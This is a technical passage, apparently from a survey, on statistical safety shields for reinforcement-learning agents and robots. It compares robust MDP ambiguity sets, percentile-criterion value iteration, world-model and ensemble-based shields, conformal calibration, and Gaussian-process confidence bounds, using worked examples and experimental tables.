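In practice nobody knows the right value function in advance, because it depends on the sets, and the sets depend on it. Petrik and Russel's algorithm RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions) handles this circular dependence by keeping a list of candidate value functions, starting with an initial guess. For each candidate and state-action pair, it uses posterior samples to find the value that the true expectation exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(*SA*). It then builds the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every candidate and solves the resulting robust MDP. If the balls are also safe for the value function of that solution, RSVF stops. Otherwise it adds this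 value function to the list and repeats. When it stops, the return estimate for its policy is safe with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. It may never stop, so in the later conference version Russel and Petrik switch to ordinary credible sets after 100 rounds.

A frequentist can't use this shortcut on a single dataset because the data are treated as random, so errors in the value function can be correlated with errors in the estimated probabilities. Hashimoto and colleagues require separate datasets for this reason. A Bayesian avoids the problem by conditioning on the data, which makes a value function computed from them a constant and leaves only the environment uncertain.

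Petrik and Russel compare the sets experimentally at 95 percent confidence, which allows the true value to be overestimated in up to 5 percent of datasets. Their simplest test has one action with five possible next states and a known value function, and they repeated it on 200 simulated datasets. The Hoeffding and credible sets never overestimated the true value. RSVF did so in about 5 percent of datasets, and its estimates were closer to the true value. The true distribution was drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the test does not show what happens with a bad prior.

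In RiverSwim, a standard task in which an agent swims against a current, credible sets with a uniform prior were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, while RSVF was clearly better than both. In a model of a growing pest population, an informative prior helped the credible sets, but RSVF again did better. Even RSVF produced no overestimates in either task, so its sets were still larger than necessary.

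### Why credible regions are too large

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) drop explicit ambiguity sets in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples has an action with three outcomes and a Dirichlet posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1. The two common outcomes each have a reward of 0.25, and the rare one has a reward of −1. At δ = 0.2, the credible L1 ball has a radius of 0.277, and the worst distribution in it has a return of 0.025. Their sample-based estimate of the return's posterior quantile is 0.17, and the exact value is 0.15.

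The same numbers describe a safety problem if the rare outcome is a crash. The ball then allows a crash probability of up to 18.6 percent, although there is an 80 percent posterior probability that the crash probability is at most 7.7 percent. The ball is so wide because, to contain the true distribution, it must also cover the uncertainty in the split between the two harmless outcomes, which has no effect on the risk.

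To avoid this, Lobo and colleagues take the quantile directly in every step of value iteration:

$$v(s) = \max_a\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big)\Big].$$

Here *r* is the reward, γ is a discount factor below one, and VaR_α is the value that the bracketed expression exceeds with posterior probability 1 − α. The algorithm estimates VaR_α by computing the expression for each posterior sample and taking the α-quantile of the results. The iteration provably converges. With α = δ/*S*, the result for any given policy is a lower bound on its true value with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

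They also compare the size of the sets. The quantile rule is equivalent to a robust MDP whose ambiguity sets change with the value function. With a lot of data, these sets approach an ellipsoid, and every credible region is larger than that ellipsoid in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}.$$

The numerator contains a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with *S* − 1 degrees of freedom, and the denominator is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. The factor grows with the square root of the number of states. At α = 0.05 it is 1.9 for five possible next states and 5.0 for fifty. It falls when many pairs share δ, and if 250 pairs share 5 percent, it is 1.3 for five next states and 2.7 for fifty. The margin of a set shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a factor of 2.7 means about seven times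 as many samples. In a gridworld, where an action can lead to only a few cells, the quantile rule saves far fewer samples.

This comparison assumes that the posterior is close to a normal distribution and that the prior no longer matters. The posterior for an accident that has never happened is strongly skewed, so the factor is a rough guide at best for the rare events that matter most for a shield.

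Lobo and colleagues trained policies on models drawn from a posterior and tested them on other models from the same posterior. The score is the return that a policy reaches in 95 percent of the test models, and higher is better. The two pest-control columns use the same model with different numbers of posterior samples.

| Method (δ = 0.05) | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control, small | Pest control |
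|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile rule | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible L1 ball | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible L1 ball, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust, no guarantee | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding ball | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile rule did best in pest control, where an action has up to fifty possible next states. In RiverSwim, its lead over the credible ball was well within the margin of error. The soft-robust method, which is designed to do well on average over the models, was narrowly the best in the inventory task. At δ = 0.3 it also beat the quantile rule in RiverSwim and in the larger pest-control task, presumably because average performance matters more when the criterion is less strict. Because the training and test models come from the same posterior, the scores measure how well each method optimises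 the criterion but not whether the posterior was right.

The quantile rule removes the slack within one action's outcomes but not between actions. On the route over ten ramps, each crossing has only two outcomes, so there are no harmless differences to ignore. Taking a quantile at each ramp, with δ divided by ten, again gives a route risk of 23 percent. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores correlations between states and actions. The same limitation applies with a hierarchical prior, which can link the slip rates of similar cells, because the shield discards that link when it combines a separate quantile or set for each cell.

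### Changing the shape of the ball

Another remedy is to change the shape of the credible set. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the gap between the robust return and the best possible *y* is at most the largest *span* of any set, divided by 1 − γ. The span is the largest difference in expected value between two members of the set. Two sets can have the same volume and very different spans, so it helps to make the set narrow in the direction that affects the value and wide in the others.

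They do this by weighting each next state when measuring distance. An L1 ball limits the weighted sum of the changes in probability, and an L∞ ball limits the largest weighted change. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, derive simple formulas for good weights. For the L1 ball, the weight of a next state is proportional to the distance between its value and the midpoint of all the values. For the L∞ ball, it is proportional to the cube root of the distance between its value and the median. The algorithm must then recompute the radius so that the reweighted set still has enough posterior probability.

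The choice of norm matters for safety. In the crash example, the crash has value 0 and the two harmless outcomes have value 1. All three values are equally far from the midpoint, so the L1 weights are equal and weighting brings no improvement. The median is 1, so the L∞ rule puts nearly all the weight on the crash. At δ = 0.2, the L∞ set allows a crash probability of up to 9.2 percent, which is about half the 18.6 percent allowed by the L1 ball and not far above the exact quantile of 7.7 percent.

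Russel and colleagues computed the returns that each set guarantees at 95 percent confidence, with 100 samples per state-action pair:

| Task | Credible L1, equal weights | Credible L1, optimised | Hoeffding L∞, equal weights | Hoeffding L∞, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 2,278 | 21,591 | 490 | 7,156 |
| Pest control | −107,348 | −7,552 | −133,427 | −42,236 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 | 124 | 242 |
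| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 | 22.9 | 26.0 |

In three of the four tasks, a Hoeffding set with optimised weights guaranteed a higher return than a credible ball with equal weights, so the shape of the set can matter more than the choice between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. When both used optimised weights, the credible sets gave the higher guarantee in every task. Behzadian and colleagues later measured how far the guaranteed return falls short of the best return in the posterior mean model. Over five tasks, optimising the weights reduced this shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average for Bayesian sets and 1.6 for frequentist ones.

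Unlike the Bayesian sets, the frequentist sets need weights that come from different data than the counts, because the frequentist proof treats the weights as fixed. Splitting a small dataset to meet this condition makes the weights worse and the radius larger.

### From returns to the probability of staying safe

All of these methods bound a return, but they carry over to shields. If an agent earns 1 for a run that never reaches a bad state and 0 otherwise, its return is the probability of staying safe. The percentile criterion then selects the policy with the best safety probability at posterior confidence 1 − δ, and that policy is acceptable if *y* is at least 1 − θ. Written in terms of risk, with no limit on the horizon, the quantile rule becomes

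$$\hat R(s) = \min_a\; Q_{1-\alpha}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat R(s')\Big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\delta}{SA},$$

where *Q* is an upper posterior quantile and $\hat R$ is 1 in every bad state. The shield permits an action if its quantile is at most θ.

This rule is enough for a memoryless shield. The test uses the same function $\hat R$ for every action, and all *SA* quantiles are upper bounds at once with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. When they are, every permitted action has a true risk of at most θ, provided the agent follows the cautious fallback policy afterwards. With a finite horizon of *h* steps, the risk function changes with the number of steps remaining, so the union bound may have to cover *h* times as many statements. A set that contains the true model covers every horizon without dividing δ any further.

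Quantiles tuned to one risk function are not enough if θ must limit the risk of a whole episode. In the robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent assigns a violation budget to each possible next state, and every assignment acts as a new value function. Their proof holds for every assignment because the ambiguity sets contain the true model. A set that RSVF tunes to one value function may be far too optimistic for another, as the single-member set was in the three-state example.

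Checking every policy separately doesn't solve the problem. Lobo and colleagues' bound holds for each policy individually with posterior probability 1 − δ, whereas Petrik and Russel's theorem for credible sets covers all policies simultaneously. The difference matters when the agent tries several policies in the real environment and keeps the one that performs best.

Suppose a junction sends the agent left with unknown probability *q* and right otherwise. Each side has a shortcut that earns a bonus but crashes 10 percent of the time. One policy takes only the left shortcut, with a risk of 0.1*q*, and the other takes only the right one, with a risk of 0.1(1 − *q*). If the risk limit θ is 6 percent, the left policy is too risky when *q* is above 0.6, and the right policy is too risky when *q* is below 0.4. If each case has a posterior probability of 5 percent, each policy passes its own test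 at δ = 5 percent. The agent then tries both for a while and keeps the one that earns more. That is the policy whose shortcut comes up more often, so it is also the riskier one. It exceeds the limit whenever *q* is above 0.6 or below 0.4, which has a posterior probability of 10 percent, twice the permitted δ. A symmetric interval that contains *q* with posterior probability 95 percent extends beyond both 0.4 and 0.6, so a shield that uses it would reject both policies.

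## Ensembles and learned world models as approximate posteriors

Counting works when an agent can try every action in every state many times. A robot with a camera rarely gets the same image twice. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so a table of counts would need a new row at almost every step, each with a single visit. The intervals and Dirichlet posteriors from such a table would be nearly as wide after a million steps as after ten. Designers therefore use neural networks, which apply what they learn from one image to similar ones. But nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights, and counting intervals don't cover its predictions.

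A **world model** is a set of networks that predicts what will happen next. An encoder compresses the current image and recent history into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and others predict the reward and whether a safety violation occurs. The model can then simulate futures without producing images. DreamerV3, a widely used world model, learns by predicting each latent state before the corresponding image arrives and comparing the prediction with the latent state computed from that image. Papers on DreamerV3 call the distribution computed from the image the posterior, but it is a distribution over latent states within one model, not over possible environments.

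### Shielding with simulated futures

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, build a shield on DreamerV3. When the agent proposes an action, the shield encodes the current state and simulates *m* futures that begin with that action and continue with the agent's usual policy. It computes the share of futures that stay safe for *n* steps. If the share is at least 1 − θ + ε, where ε is a margin for error, the shield permits the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action from a backup policy trained separately to avoid violations.

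The recursion in earlier sections assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, whereas this test assumes that it keeps following its usual policy. That makes the test stricter, because in reality the shield could intervene before many of the simulated accidents. But the test does not check whether the backup policy can still prevent harm when it takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli rely on that policy having converged in training.

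Their first theorem covers a shield that can simulate the true environment. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated share is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With ε and δ at 5 percent, this takes 738 futures. The second theorem covers a learned model, and requires its predictions to be close to the truth in every state. If *T* is the true distribution over next states under the agent's policy and $\hat T$ the learned one, the requirement is

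$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat T(\cdot\mid s)\big) \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2} \quad\text{for every } s,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. By Pinsker's inequality, the model then misplaces at most ε/(2*n*) of the probability at each step. Over *n* steps these errors add up to at most ε/2. The other half of ε is left for sampling error, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of futures, to 2,952 in the example.

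Simulated futures take only computing time, so the shield can run enough of them to make the sampling error as small as needed. Extra simulations do not correct errors in the model. If a ramp's true slip probability is 10 percent and the model puts it at 1 percent, three thousand simulated crossings will give an estimate near 1 percent, and three million will give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. The δ in the theorem is only the chance of an unlucky batch of simulated futures in a single check, so it does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong.

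The theorem makes a demanding assumption about the model's accuracy. With ε at 5 percent and a horizon of 20 steps, the model may misplace at most 0.125 percentage points of probability in any state. By Hoeffding's inequality, establishing that accuracy with 95 percent confidence for one ramp's slip probability takes about 1.2 million real crossings. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and say it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space, although accuracy in the states that matter for safety might be enough. They also argue that DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on the mismatch. But training reduces an average over recorded data, while the theorem requires a limit in every state, including those the shield has kept the agent away from.

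They tested the shield in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a vehicle must reach goals without touching hazards, using an agent that saw only images. The shield alone led to erratic rewards, which they think happened because the agent and the backup policy conflicted. The agent would steer towards a goal through a hazard, the backup policy would brake, and the agent would steer the same way again. They therefore also penalised the agent for predicted violations during training. The table compares a shielded agent trained with the simplest of three such penalties with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent that has its own penalty, averaged over five training runs.

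| Task | Training frames | Violations, shield | Violations, no shield | Return, shield | Return, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded agents had 43 to 63 percent fewer violations and earned less reward. They still committed roughly one or two violations per hundred frames. The two kinds of agent also had different penalties, so the shield may not account for the whole reduction in violations. The totals also do not show whether violations occurred as often as the simulated futures predicted, which is the subject of the second theorem.

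### What disagreement between networks measures

A single world model gives no indication of where it is unreliable. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit those data. Where data are missing, many predictions are compatible with what the networks have learned, so their different starting weights can lead them to different answers.

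Disagreement is distinct from the randomness that each network predicts. If five networks all put the slip probability of a ramp at 10 percent, they agree, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. If four put it at zero and one at 50 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the networks have different views of the ramp. One way to isolate the disagreement is to subtract the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their pooled prediction:

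$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k).$$

Here $\hat f_k$ is the distribution that member *k* predicts, and *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. In the first case *u* is zero, and in the second it is positive.

The members of an ensemble are generally not draws from a posterior, so treating them as such in the rules for a Bayesian shield is generally not justified. They are the end points of a few training runs, all counted equally. Their spread depends on the starting weights, the network design and when training stops, and it need not match the spread of any posterior.

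The ramp example shows how much ensemble disagreement can differ from posterior uncertainty. Suppose each member learns a single slip probability from the same 40 trials, none of which had a slip. The best-fitting value is zero, so fully trained members all predict zero and don't disagree. With a uniform prior, the posterior still has a 95 percent upper quantile of 7.0 percent. Training each member on its own random resample of the trials doesn't help, because no resample contains a slip either. The ensemble is therefore least informative about accidents that have not happened yet, which are the ones a shield most needs to account for.

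In special cases, an ensemble samples the posterior exactly. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, it is enough to add fresh noise to each member's data and pull its weights towards a separate draw from the prior. Even then, a small ensemble can easily miss unlikely possibilities. If a model in which the action is dangerous has a posterior probability of 5 percent, five independent draws will all miss it 77 percent of the time.

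Ensemble members can also agree and be wrong. They usually share an architecture, a dataset and a training method, so they may all extend the same pattern to cases where it no longer holds. If the data contain only dry ramps and a wet ramp looks dry in poor light, every member may predict a safe crossing. A shared encoder makes this worse. If it gives a full bottle and an empty bottle the same latent state, every member receives the same input for both, so their agreement can't be used to tell the bottles apart.

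### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses ensemble disagreement in a latent safety filter, a shield for robots that works from the latent state of a world model. Without a measure of uncertainty, such a filter can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the training data never included a car entering a certain danger zone. When the world model simulated the car driving into the zone, the simulated car jumped to a safe place, so a shield relying on the simulation would have let the car drive on.

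Their shield uses an ensemble of five or ten networks that predict the next latent state, each giving a Gaussian distribution. To compute *u*, they use an entropy for which mixtures of Gaussians have a simple formula, $H(p) = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$. For two members predicting one number, with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance *d* apart, this gives

$$u = \ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}.$$

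The result is 0 when the members agree, 0.38 when their means are two standard deviations apart, and at most ln 2, or 0.69. The same distance between means gives a smaller result when the members predict more noise, so the result understates their disagreement if they overestimate the noise.

The shield treats a transition with *u* above a threshold as a failure, just like a collision. It then computes, for each state, how close the robot will come to either kind of failure if it does its best to avoid both. The shield can therefore intervene while the robot can still avoid entering an unfamiliar state.

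In a driving simulation, the team trained the model on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the unsafe zones at the edges. The shield recognised 95 percent of the unsafe states and accepted 93 percent of the safe ones. A simpler measure, the variance of the members' mean predictions, did almost as well, recognising 97 percent of the unsafe states and accepting 88 percent of the safe ones. The threshold mattered more than the choice of measure, and when the team raised it by 0.3, the shield recognised only 43 percent of the unsafe states. A detector that checked only whether the predicted latent state was familiar, without using the action leading to it, recognised 56 percent, because the model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations.

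In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Shield | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and entropy-based disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and variance of mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

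The shield that used disagreement had a third fewer failures than the one that covered only the recorded kinds of failure, but one attempt in five still failed. The variance measure had a slightly lower failure rate because it often stopped the robot from finishing. The team also tested the shields on a real arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The shield with disagreement prevented more collapses than the one without it.

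Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can be wrong in familiar states too, and that an ensemble trained separately from the world model may not reflect that model's uncertainty. They do not claim a guarantee for the whole shield.

### Conformal calibration

A network can rank actions well by risk and still give poor probabilities. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) added an extra training term to a collision predictor for simulated manipulation tasks. This reduced its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04 but barely changed its ability to rank risky actions above safe ones. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, after grouping similar predictions. They combine the predictions with the spread from an ensemble or a similar method, but every safety guarantee comes from a separate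 shield with fixed geometric rules. The test data came from the same benchmark as the training data, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

**Conformal calibration** avoids relying on the stated probabilities. The designer holds back *n* examples from training and computes a score for each, such as the disagreement *u*. The threshold $\hat q$ is the *k*-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$. For the score $s_{n+1}$ of a new example,

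$$\Pr(s_{n+1} \le \hat q) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The *n* + 1 scores only have to be **exchangeable**, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1, so it is among the *k* smallest with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1). This argument needs no prior and no accurate model, so the threshold is valid even when the score is bad, though it is then often useless.

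The guarantee is frequentist, but it applies to the next example rather than to the model, and it holds on average over calibration sets. The actual error rate of a threshold varies from one set to another. With 50 calibration examples and δ at 12 percent, it has a mean of 11.8 percent and a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

What the guarantee means for safety depends on the examples used for calibration. Seo and colleagues calibrate their threshold on familiar trajectories. They give each trajectory a single score, an upper quantile of its *u* values, because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. The calibration limits how often the shield mistakes a familiar trajectory for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it makes the more dangerous error of mistaking an unfamiliar trajectory for a familiar one.

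To limit how often the shield misses hazards, the designer has to calibrate it on examples of hazards. The shield refuses an action if its risk score is at or above the *k*-th smallest score among *n* recorded hazards, with $k = \lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$. The shield then misses a new hazard with probability at most δ. This requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 49 for a limit of 2 percent and 999 for a limit of 0.1 percent, and someone has to cause or simulate an accident to record each one.

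Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested latent world models on a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. The bottle may be full of rice or empty, and the camera can't show which until rice comes out. With the bottle full, a world model that used only camera images assigned a spill risk below 20 percent to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor did so only once in 50 trials.

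The team then calibrated both shields on 50 recorded spills, with a target of 12 percent. The resulting thresholds were a predicted spill risk of 2 percent for the camera model and 24 percent for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each shield let the robot spill 14 percent of the time, close to the target. Because the camera model underestimated the spill risk, calibration made its shield so strict that it also blocked most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, it allowed pouring in 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the shield with touch.

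### How much caution the latent state forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a shield has to refuse because of what its encoder leaves out. They group recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The **overlap** is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A shield that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell with a hazard to accept none of the recorded hazards, so the overlap is the lowest share of safe transitions it can refuse.

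They tested three designs in a maze where a planner steers a ball around a block. The block's position changes from run to run and is visible only in the camera images. An action is a hazard if the ball touches something during it or while braking afterwards. The shield brakes whenever it refuses an action. Each design uses a trained classifier, which can make finer distinctions than the cells, with a conformal limit of 2 percent on accepted hazards.

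| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The world model as well | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three shields accepted about 2 percent of hazards overall, as intended. The world model's encoder left the block out of its latent state, although the block appears in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, making the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first shield never distinguished the two scenes, while the shield with a separate encoder did so in 86 percent of pairs. An ensemble built on the first shield's latent state could not have helped, because every member would receive almost identical inputs for the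 two scenes.

Without a shield, the planner also reached 72 percent of the goals, but the ball touched a wall in 37 percent of runs and the block in 11 percent. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6 and 1 percent. Wall contacts were even rarer with the other two shields, largely because they stopped the planner so often.

The overlap is only a relative measure, because it changes with the number of groups of latent states. For the separate encoder, it was 52 to 54 percent with half as many groups and 37 percent with twice as many. The classifier also affects the results. A classifier that received the ball's exact state and the block's position refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model.

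### When the shield changes the data

The conformal guarantee requires new examples to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. A shield that works as intended can still break this condition, because it changes which states the agent visits, and those states may no longer resemble the recorded ones.

The maze results show how much this could matter. The first shield accepted 1.8 percent of all test hazards but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block, so the block caused at most about 12 percent of the test hazards. If the block caused half of all hazards, the same shield would accept more than 7.5 percent of them, nearly four times its limit. Such a shift is plausible because a shield that steers the ball away from walls leaves it more time to run into other things. A planner can make the problem worse by searching for actions that look good in the world model, because this search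 favours actions whose danger the model underestimates. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their shields on random actions and left planned actions for future work.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five networks to estimate how safe a state is in a simulated highway-overtaking task, with a fallback policy for each network. They used conformal calibration to measure how much each network overestimated safety, and the shield subtracted that amount from the estimate before deciding whether to intervene. The calibrated shield therefore intervened earlier than the one that had collected the calibration data, and it handed control to the fallback policy in states where that policy had little training.

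More cautious settings did not consistently reduce the number of violations, although they should have. The network with the largest correction had violations in 22 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for the one with the smallest. Tabbara and colleagues attribute the pattern to this shift and to the small number of runs, 50 per setting.

They also combined the five networks into an ensemble, though not to measure disagreement. The shield permits an action if at least one network rates it safe after the correction, and otherwise follows the fallback policy of the network with the highest rating. This rule is optimistic. Each correction may fail 6 percent of the time, so the most favourable of the five could fail up to 30 percent of the time. In the tests, however, the ensemble had violations in only 4 percent of runs when it could change networks at every step, compared with an average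 of 8 percent for the individual networks and 46 percent without a shield. The best single network had violations in 2 percent, a difference of only one run in 50. The ensemble helped mainly by avoiding the risk of picking the worst network by accident.

None of these experiments compares an ensemble's predicted probabilities with observed frequencies in unfamiliar states. The driving test by Seo and colleagues comes closest. It shows that disagreement within the ensemble can reveal a region missing from the data, but it doesn't show that a given level of disagreement corresponds to a given risk.

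Tabbara and colleagues deal with the shift by testing the finished shield. They fix the complete policy, run it from *N* starting states drawn as they would be in use, and count the runs with a violation, *k*. They model the probability of a safe run with a beta distribution with parameters *N* − *k* and *k* + 1. Its 5 percent quantile equals the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit, so this is the same test as the one for the ramp, applied to whole runs instead of crossings. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which supports an upper limit of 12.1 percent on the violation rate. The test works for any policy, however poor its world model, but it covers only the policy that produced the runs, so it must be repeated after every update if the shield keeps learning.

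## Gaussian-process shields: one posterior, two kinds of bound

A **Gaussian process** is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. When a system's state is a short list of continuous numbers, such as a robot's position, speed and tilt, a computer can calculate this model's posterior exactly, whereas the spread of an ensemble need not match any posterior. After training on observed transitions, the model gives a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. A shield can block an action if the band of β standard deviations around the mean reaches an unsafe state. Depending on β and on the assumptions about the system, that band is a credible set, a confidence set or neither.

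### From measurements to a mean and a deviation

Suppose the robot has to brake on the wet ramp. Let *f*(*x*) be how much further it slides from speed *x* than a textbook formula predicts. Under the prior, *f*(*x*) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm at every speed. The kernel *k*(*x*, *x′*) is the prior covariance between the values at two speeds. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

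$$k(x,x') = v^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

here with *v* = 10 cm and a length scale ℓ of 1 m/s. Values at nearby speeds are then almost equal, and values at distant speeds are almost independent. If the measurements *y* have Gaussian noise with variance λ, the posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

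where *K* holds the kernel values between the measured speeds, **k**(*x*) holds those between *x* and the measured speeds, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose the robot brakes once at 2 m/s and slides 5 cm further than predicted, with a measurement noise of 1 cm. The posterior for the extra distance (mean ± one standard deviation) is 5.0 ± 1.0 cm at 2 m/s, 3.0 ± 8.0 cm at 3 m/s and 0.1 ± 10.0 cm at 5 m/s. If the robot has 20 cm to spare at 3 m/s, a shield with β = 1.96 permits the manoeuvre, because its upper limit is 18.6 cm. With β = 3, the limit is 26.9 cm and the shield blocks it.

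The formula for σ uses the locations of the measurements but not their results, so σ is only as reliable as the kernel. If the robot had slid 50 cm further than predicted, which is five standard deviations under this prior, the band would be just as wide.

### If the dynamics are a draw from the prior

For one speed and one dataset, the posterior is an ordinary Gaussian, and β = 1.96 gives a 95 percent credible interval. A shield needs the band to hold at many inputs and after many updates. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived a suitable β for an algorithm that searches for the maximum of an unknown function. If *f* is a draw from the prior and *D* is a finite set of inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, *f* stays within the band at every input in *D* and in every round *t* when

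$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\,\delta}}.$$

(They write β*ₜ* for the square of this number.) A Gaussian variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, and a union bound extends this to all inputs and rounds. The factor |*D*| divides δ among the inputs, and π²*t*²/6 divides it among the rounds in shares that add up to δ. For a continuous range of inputs, Srinivas and colleagues use a grid that becomes finer each round, which adds a term that grows with the number of input dimensions.

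As with any credible set, the band may fail far more often than δ on one particular ramp.

### If the dynamics are a fixed function

A frequentist treats *f* as fixed and needs some other way to rule out wild behaviour between measurements. The kernel provides one. It defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm that is larger for functions that are steeper or more wiggly. Under the squared exponential kernel, a function with norm at most *B* never exceeds *Bv* in size, and between two inputs a distance *s* apart it changes by at most

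$$B\,v\,\sqrt{2-2e^{-s^2/2\ell^2}}.$$

With *B* = 2, the robot's extra sliding distance stays within 20 cm and differs by at most 2 cm between speeds 0.1 m/s apart. If the wheels suddenly lose grip at some speed, the distance jumps, and no *B* is large enough.

For a function with norm at most *B*, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the band contains *f* at every input and in every round at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

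$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

This is a confidence sequence for a whole function. *B* covers the error that would remain even without noise, which arises because the posterior mean shrinks towards zero where data are sparse. *R* measures the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. The maximum information gain γ*ₜ₋₁* is the most information that any *t* − 1 measurements could provide about *f*. It equals ½ ln det(*I* + *K*/λ) for the most informative choice of inputs, and it grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. The theorem sets λ just above 1, regardless of the actual noise level.

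The proof reuses the gambler from the ramp, who now bets on the noise and spreads the initial capital over functions drawn from the Gaussian process. As before, the prior need not be plausible, and Chowdhury and Gopalan call it "only an aid to algorithm design".

Srinivas and colleagues gave an earlier bound for fixed functions, $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma\ln^3(t/\delta)}$, which *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls quite loose. The table compares the multipliers after 99 measurements, with δ = 5 percent, *v* = *R* = 1, *B* = 2 and an assumed information gain of 10.

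| Where the band holds | Assumption about *f* | β |
|---|---|---|
| One input, one round | Draw from the prior | 2.0 |
| 1,000 inputs, every round | Draw from the prior | 6.3 |
| Every input, every round (Chowdhury and Gopalan) | Norm at most 2 | 7.3 |
| Every input, every round (Srinivas and colleagues) | Norm at most 2 | about 1,150 |

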